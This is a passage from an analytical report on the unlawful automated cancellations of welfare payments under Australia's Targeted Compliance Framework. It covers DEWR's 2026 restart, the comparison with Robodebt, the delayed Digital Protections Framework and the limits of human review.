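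This order makes technical sense, but it brought back the most heavily used kind of cancellation first. The Antipoverty Centre's figure of more than 80,000 cancellations in a year is roughly 180 times the annual rate of the unlawful cancellations for persistent failures. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, The Antipoverty Centre (2026) objects that payments can once more end without human oversight. Duggan promised better guidance for decision-makers under section 42AM, but his plans for "enhanced human decision making" concern the powers that have yet to return. A human check would still be useful under section 42AM because the Secretary can end a suspension before the four weeks run out. An officer who looked at the case in time could restore the payment of someone who was in hospital or had never received the notice.

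### Whether DEWR met its own test

In August 2025 James said DEWR would not resume reductions or cancellations "unless and until it can be clearly demonstrated" that the supporting process complied with the law. A year later Duggan wrote that provisions would return once "I am satisfied" that the processes and IT systems would work as intended and within the law. The Secretary has to make the decision under either wording, but James's implies evidence that other people can examine. Duggan's conditions included testing and assurance work, but he did not say who would do it.

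Five members of the reference group that DEWR set up for the TCF issued a joint statement on 19 October 2026, the day the department confirmed the restart. The Antipoverty Centre, ACOSS, Inclusion Australia, Economic Justice Australia and the national body for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander legal services said DEWR had not adequately demonstrated how its processes would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions, or satisfactorily answered their questions about whether suspensions were lawful. ACOSS added that the Digital Protections Framework was still not in place. The next day, six days before the planned restart, Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported DEWR's response that the "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training were on the way.

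The five groups oppose all compulsory activities for welfare recipients and want the government to abolish the TCF, so no repair would have satisfied them. But some of their objections do not depend on that position. For example, they say people routinely wait more than three hours on DEWR's National Customer Service Line for help with unfair penalties. If so, a person with a prepaid phone and a suspended payment may be unable to fix the problem within four weeks, even if the software now counts those weeks correctly. DEWR could answer this objection by publishing waiting times, and their objection about legality by releasing its legal review.

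Duggan expects the remaining powers to return in the first quarter of 2027 and promised an update before the end of 2026. The latest statement listed in DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* is from 19 October.

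## Did the government repeat the mistakes of Robodebt?

Comparisons between the TCF and Robodebt spread after the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the 964 cancellations unlawful in August 2025. Green Left headlined its article *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’*. In Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, Jay Coonan of the Antipoverty Centre said that "like Robodebt" the system caused distress and hardship to hundreds of thousands of very poor people. When DEWR announced the restart in October 2026, the head of ACOSS, Cassandra Goldie, called for strong digital safeguards after the "catastrophic administrative failures of recent years, including Robodebt". In comments the Antipoverty Centre published alongside Goldie's, Kate Allingham, who runs Economic Justice Australia, said people with enough time to understand each case should make these decisions.

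The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* also attacked the restart. Greens senator David Shoebridge had earlier told InnovationAus that Robodebt exposed a lack of accountability among senior public servants who behave badly in one area and then "pop up in another area", sometimes with a promotion.

These critics are making different arguments. Coonan objects to the hardship that compulsory activities cause, and that objection would apply even if every cancellation had been lawful. A narrower charge can be tested against the record, which is that the government knew from Robodebt how an automated welfare scheme goes wrong and let it happen again. This charge is fairly strong when applied to what officials did after the royal commission reported in July 2023, but weaker when applied to how the fault began.

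### What the royal commission said, and when

In a passage on automation quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the royal commission blamed design frameworks that were "missing or not followed", a lack of care and skill in design, the suppression of concerns, and officials' disregard for the consequences of the technology. Two of its 57 recommendations dealt with automated decisions across government. The New Daily (2026) quotes them as calling for "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate" and for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

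The commission also found that the Department of Social Services had internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging incomes did not fit the legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view in draft advice, but the department never had that advice finalised. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019.

The 2022 amendment to the TCF took effect 15 months before the commission reported, so it was not a response to the commission, although Green Left presents it as a law meant to spare job seekers another round of harsh automated decisions. Officials could not have ignored the commission's findings in 2022. But Robodebt had already collapsed by 2021, so anyone drafting welfare law had reason to ask whether the software still matched the law.

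### Software that did not match the law

In both schemes, a computer process affected people's money in a way the law did not permit, and did so in every similar case. But the legal starting points were very different. Robodebt produced debts that many people did not owe, whereas Parliament had allowed cancellations under the TCF.

That difference counts in DEWR's favour, but less than it first appears to. DEWR's own case reviews implied that about two thirds of the 964 people should have kept their payments, so for most of the group both the procedure and the result were wrong.

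The one-word change also explains only part of what went wrong. In its reply to the Ombudsman, DEWR acknowledged a "clear consistency of views" among its reviewers that it had not properly translated law and policy into decisions and software in either 2018 or 2022. It also admitted that its checks were fragmented between legal, policy and operational staff. Unlike Robodebt, which began with a method that had no legal basis, the TCF began with a lawful penalty, although its software was already faulty in other ways.

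### Who had warned them

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that advocacy groups and others had warned the agencies about the risks of automation since the TCF began, including that it would probably harm the most vulnerable job seekers most. Submissions to the parliamentary inquiry into the 2022 bill raised the same risks. ACOSS had opposed the whole framework from the start.

These warnings were general, and an official could have taken them seriously and still overlooked the word "may". Services Australia asked specifically about removing "must" but did not pursue the question after DEWR's assurance. Nothing in the Ombudsman's account suggests that anyone suppressed it. This failing is less serious than what the royal commission found in Robodebt, though that does not reduce the harm to a person whose payment stops.

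According to InnovationAus, Deloitte's review found that senior officials directly responsible for the program did not know about the system's defects as late as May 2025. Natalie James, then DEWR's Secretary, had described those defects publicly three months earlier. This is harder to excuse than missing an outside group's warning, because the officials' own department had announced the defects.

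### What officials did with legal doubt

The external lawyers warned about the cancellations two months after the royal commission's report. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice and did not receive the final version until September 2024. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused cancellations as soon as the doubt arose, but thought the March 2024 draft gave it enough to act on. The department continued the cancellations until July, leaving job seekers to bear the risk that the decisions were unlawful.

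The closest resemblance to Robodebt is that in both cases a department continued a practice after receiving draft advice that it was probably unlawful. DEWR was too slow to act, but James stopped the cancellations about four months after receiving the draft, before the advice was final. The Robodebt draft of 2018 led to no action for more than a year.

Its record on openness is similarly mixed. On 28 November 2024, nearly five months after the pause began, DEWR said in a note published with its quarterly statistics that cancellations "may have been applied incorrectly" and that it had stopped them. This was a poor way to reach people who had lost payments. James gave her first full public account in February 2025.

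DEWR reported the problem to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office itself, shortly before ACOSS raised its own concerns there on 6 December. The Ombudsman thought the department should have done so in July. The royal commission found that, during Robodebt, departments had misled an earlier Ombudsman's investigation. DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the August 2025 report, and the Ombudsman credited it in a media release with "positive steps" while cancellations were on hold.

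### The safeguard Parliament ordered

The argument that the government repeated Robodebt's mistakes is strongest on the Digital Protections Framework. When the 2022 bill was before Parliament, the employment minister, Stuart Robert, agreed to require legally binding safeguards after stakeholders raised concerns. Section 159A of the amending Act requires DEWR's Secretary to make these safeguards by legislative instrument, but sets no deadline. They must cover natural justice (broadly, a fair hearing and an unbiased decision-maker), human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility.

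DEWR drafted an instrument to guard against harm from automated decisions and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023. It was still a draft when the royal commission released its report. Partly because of the report, the Secretary then postponed the instrument to make it consistent with the rules on automated decisions that the Attorney-General's Department was considering for the whole government. In November 2023 a parliamentary committee on employment services recommended that DEWR develop the framework, but the department kept waiting.

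The Ombudsman accepted that DEWR wanted to avoid inconsistent rules but did not accept that this justified having none, because the Secretary could have made the instrument and revised it later. A delay of more than three years did not satisfy the Act. DEWR also told the Ombudsman that the draft would mostly write existing protections into law. This weakens the department's case, because if the protections already existed, making them binding would have taken little work, and they had not revealed the missing discretion.

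The Commonwealth Ombudsman thinks the framework's safeguards could have reduced the risk of the unlawful cancellations. DEWR's draft required reasonable steps to ensure quality checks on the design of automated processes, and reasonable transparency for the people affected. But DEWR did have quality checks, and they compared the software with its business rules, so a duty to check would have helped only if someone had compared the software with the Act.

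In August 2026 DEWR finally published a new draft, with comments open until 28 September. According to DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines*, the instrument would apply to all Commonwealth employment programs and set out principles, backed by a public register that the government would update every year. A companion instrument would explain how people can meet their existing obligations and when a job may be unsuitable on health or safety grounds. Outsiders could learn a lot from the register about how the software works, depending on what DEWR puts in it, but yearly updates would be slow to reveal a new fault.

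The framework has still not been made. DEWR is considering the comments it received and aims for the instrument to commence in 2027, almost five years after Parliament required it. Cancellations under section 42AM resumed four weeks after the consultation closed.

### The wider law on automation

DEWR had been waiting for rules on automation that did not exist. In 2023 the government agreed to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, according to Brookes's *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. It also accepted that the framework must make automation much more transparent and give people clear ways to seek review. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, built on both of the royal commission's recommendations. The consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Seven months after it ended,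 the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) still said the department was "considering the development" of a framework.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the work. That sits awkwardly with The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), according to which the government has made no commitment to introduce safeguards. Either way, there was no law by September 2026. On the 7th of that month Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill of her own to require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as the framework the royal commission recommended. Bills from independents seldom become law without government support.

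Some practice has changed since. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026), guidance for officials who commission legislation, warns that Senate committees will ask whether a computer is to make discretionary decisions, and whether fixed criteria might prevent a decision on the merits of each case. These are the right questions for provisions that authorise automation, but the 2022 amendment changed the wording of a penalty and did not change the general power to use computers. A committee looking only for new powers to automate could have missed it, as DEWR's lawyers did.

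### A human in the loop

The usual remedy for automated injustice is to have a person take part in the decision, known as keeping "a human in the loop". The royal commission gave good reason for this when it named the removal of people from the process as a key cause of harm. DEWR's plan for the powers still on hold also relies on human involvement.

But every unlawful cancellation under section 42AF(2) already involved a person, the Services Australia officer who ruled on the excuse. That officer could not reject the excuse and still find the penalty too harsh, so the ruling was only an input to an automated decision.

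Officers made a difference where the process let them, such as by rejecting failures that providers had reported. They were much less able to catch software bugs. An officer who saw that someone was in the Penalty Zone had little reason to suspect that the software should have released that person weeks earlier. Human judgement can correct a harsh rule or a provider's bad report, but finding a wrong date or zone requires testing the software.

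Later review by a person does not guarantee that errors will be corrected either. Kate Chaney warns in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that new tools in aged care and disability support leave people little power to override the computer. The New Daily describes automated assessments in which a reviewer who finds a problem can only order another assessment, which the system also decides.

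The tribunal case of Mr R, who lost JobSeeker Payment two days after Centrelink granted it, suggests that people can make such mistakes without an algorithm. O'Donovan, who describes the case, does not say that a computer made the decision. Mr R gave Centrelink a medical certificate on 24 June 2025, the day after his first interview, which covered him until 24 September. Centrelink did not record the exemption until 19 July, and four days later it cancelled his payment anyway. It later confirmed to the tribunal that it had never sent him a notice of the Job Plan deadline he had missed.

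Mr R asked for an internal review on 11 August. The review officer had the authority to correct the mistake but upheld the decision after almost eight months, describing it as the rejection of a claim instead of the cancellation of a payment. The law also allowed officials to excuse Mr R from the requirement, but the tribunal noted that no legislative instrument set out how to use that discretion.

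The discretion in section 42AF(2) has a similar gap. The Ombudsman observed that the 2022 wording did not specify what an officer should consider. If DEWR restores that power in early 2027 by adding a button to the screen, without guidance on when a penalty is disproportionate, officers may well make the same choice every time. Duggan says DEWR staff take mandatory annual training that covers discretion. That is a start, but the officers who will decide these cases work for Services Australia, which has promised its own training.

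One case cannot show how often this happens, and few such cases become known. O'Donovan explains that the pace and nature of decisions about mutual obligations make them less likely to reach a court or tribunal. Kyrou (2026), President of the Administrative Review Tribunal, writes in *Identifying and Notifying Systemic Issues* that the royal commission's report informed key provisions of the 2024 Act behind the tribunal. The scarcity of such cases limits this post-Robodebt reform, because the tribunal can find a pattern only in the cases that people bring to it. Centrelink eventually paid Mr R from 16 July 2025, so he seems to have spent most of a year disputing about three weeks of payments.
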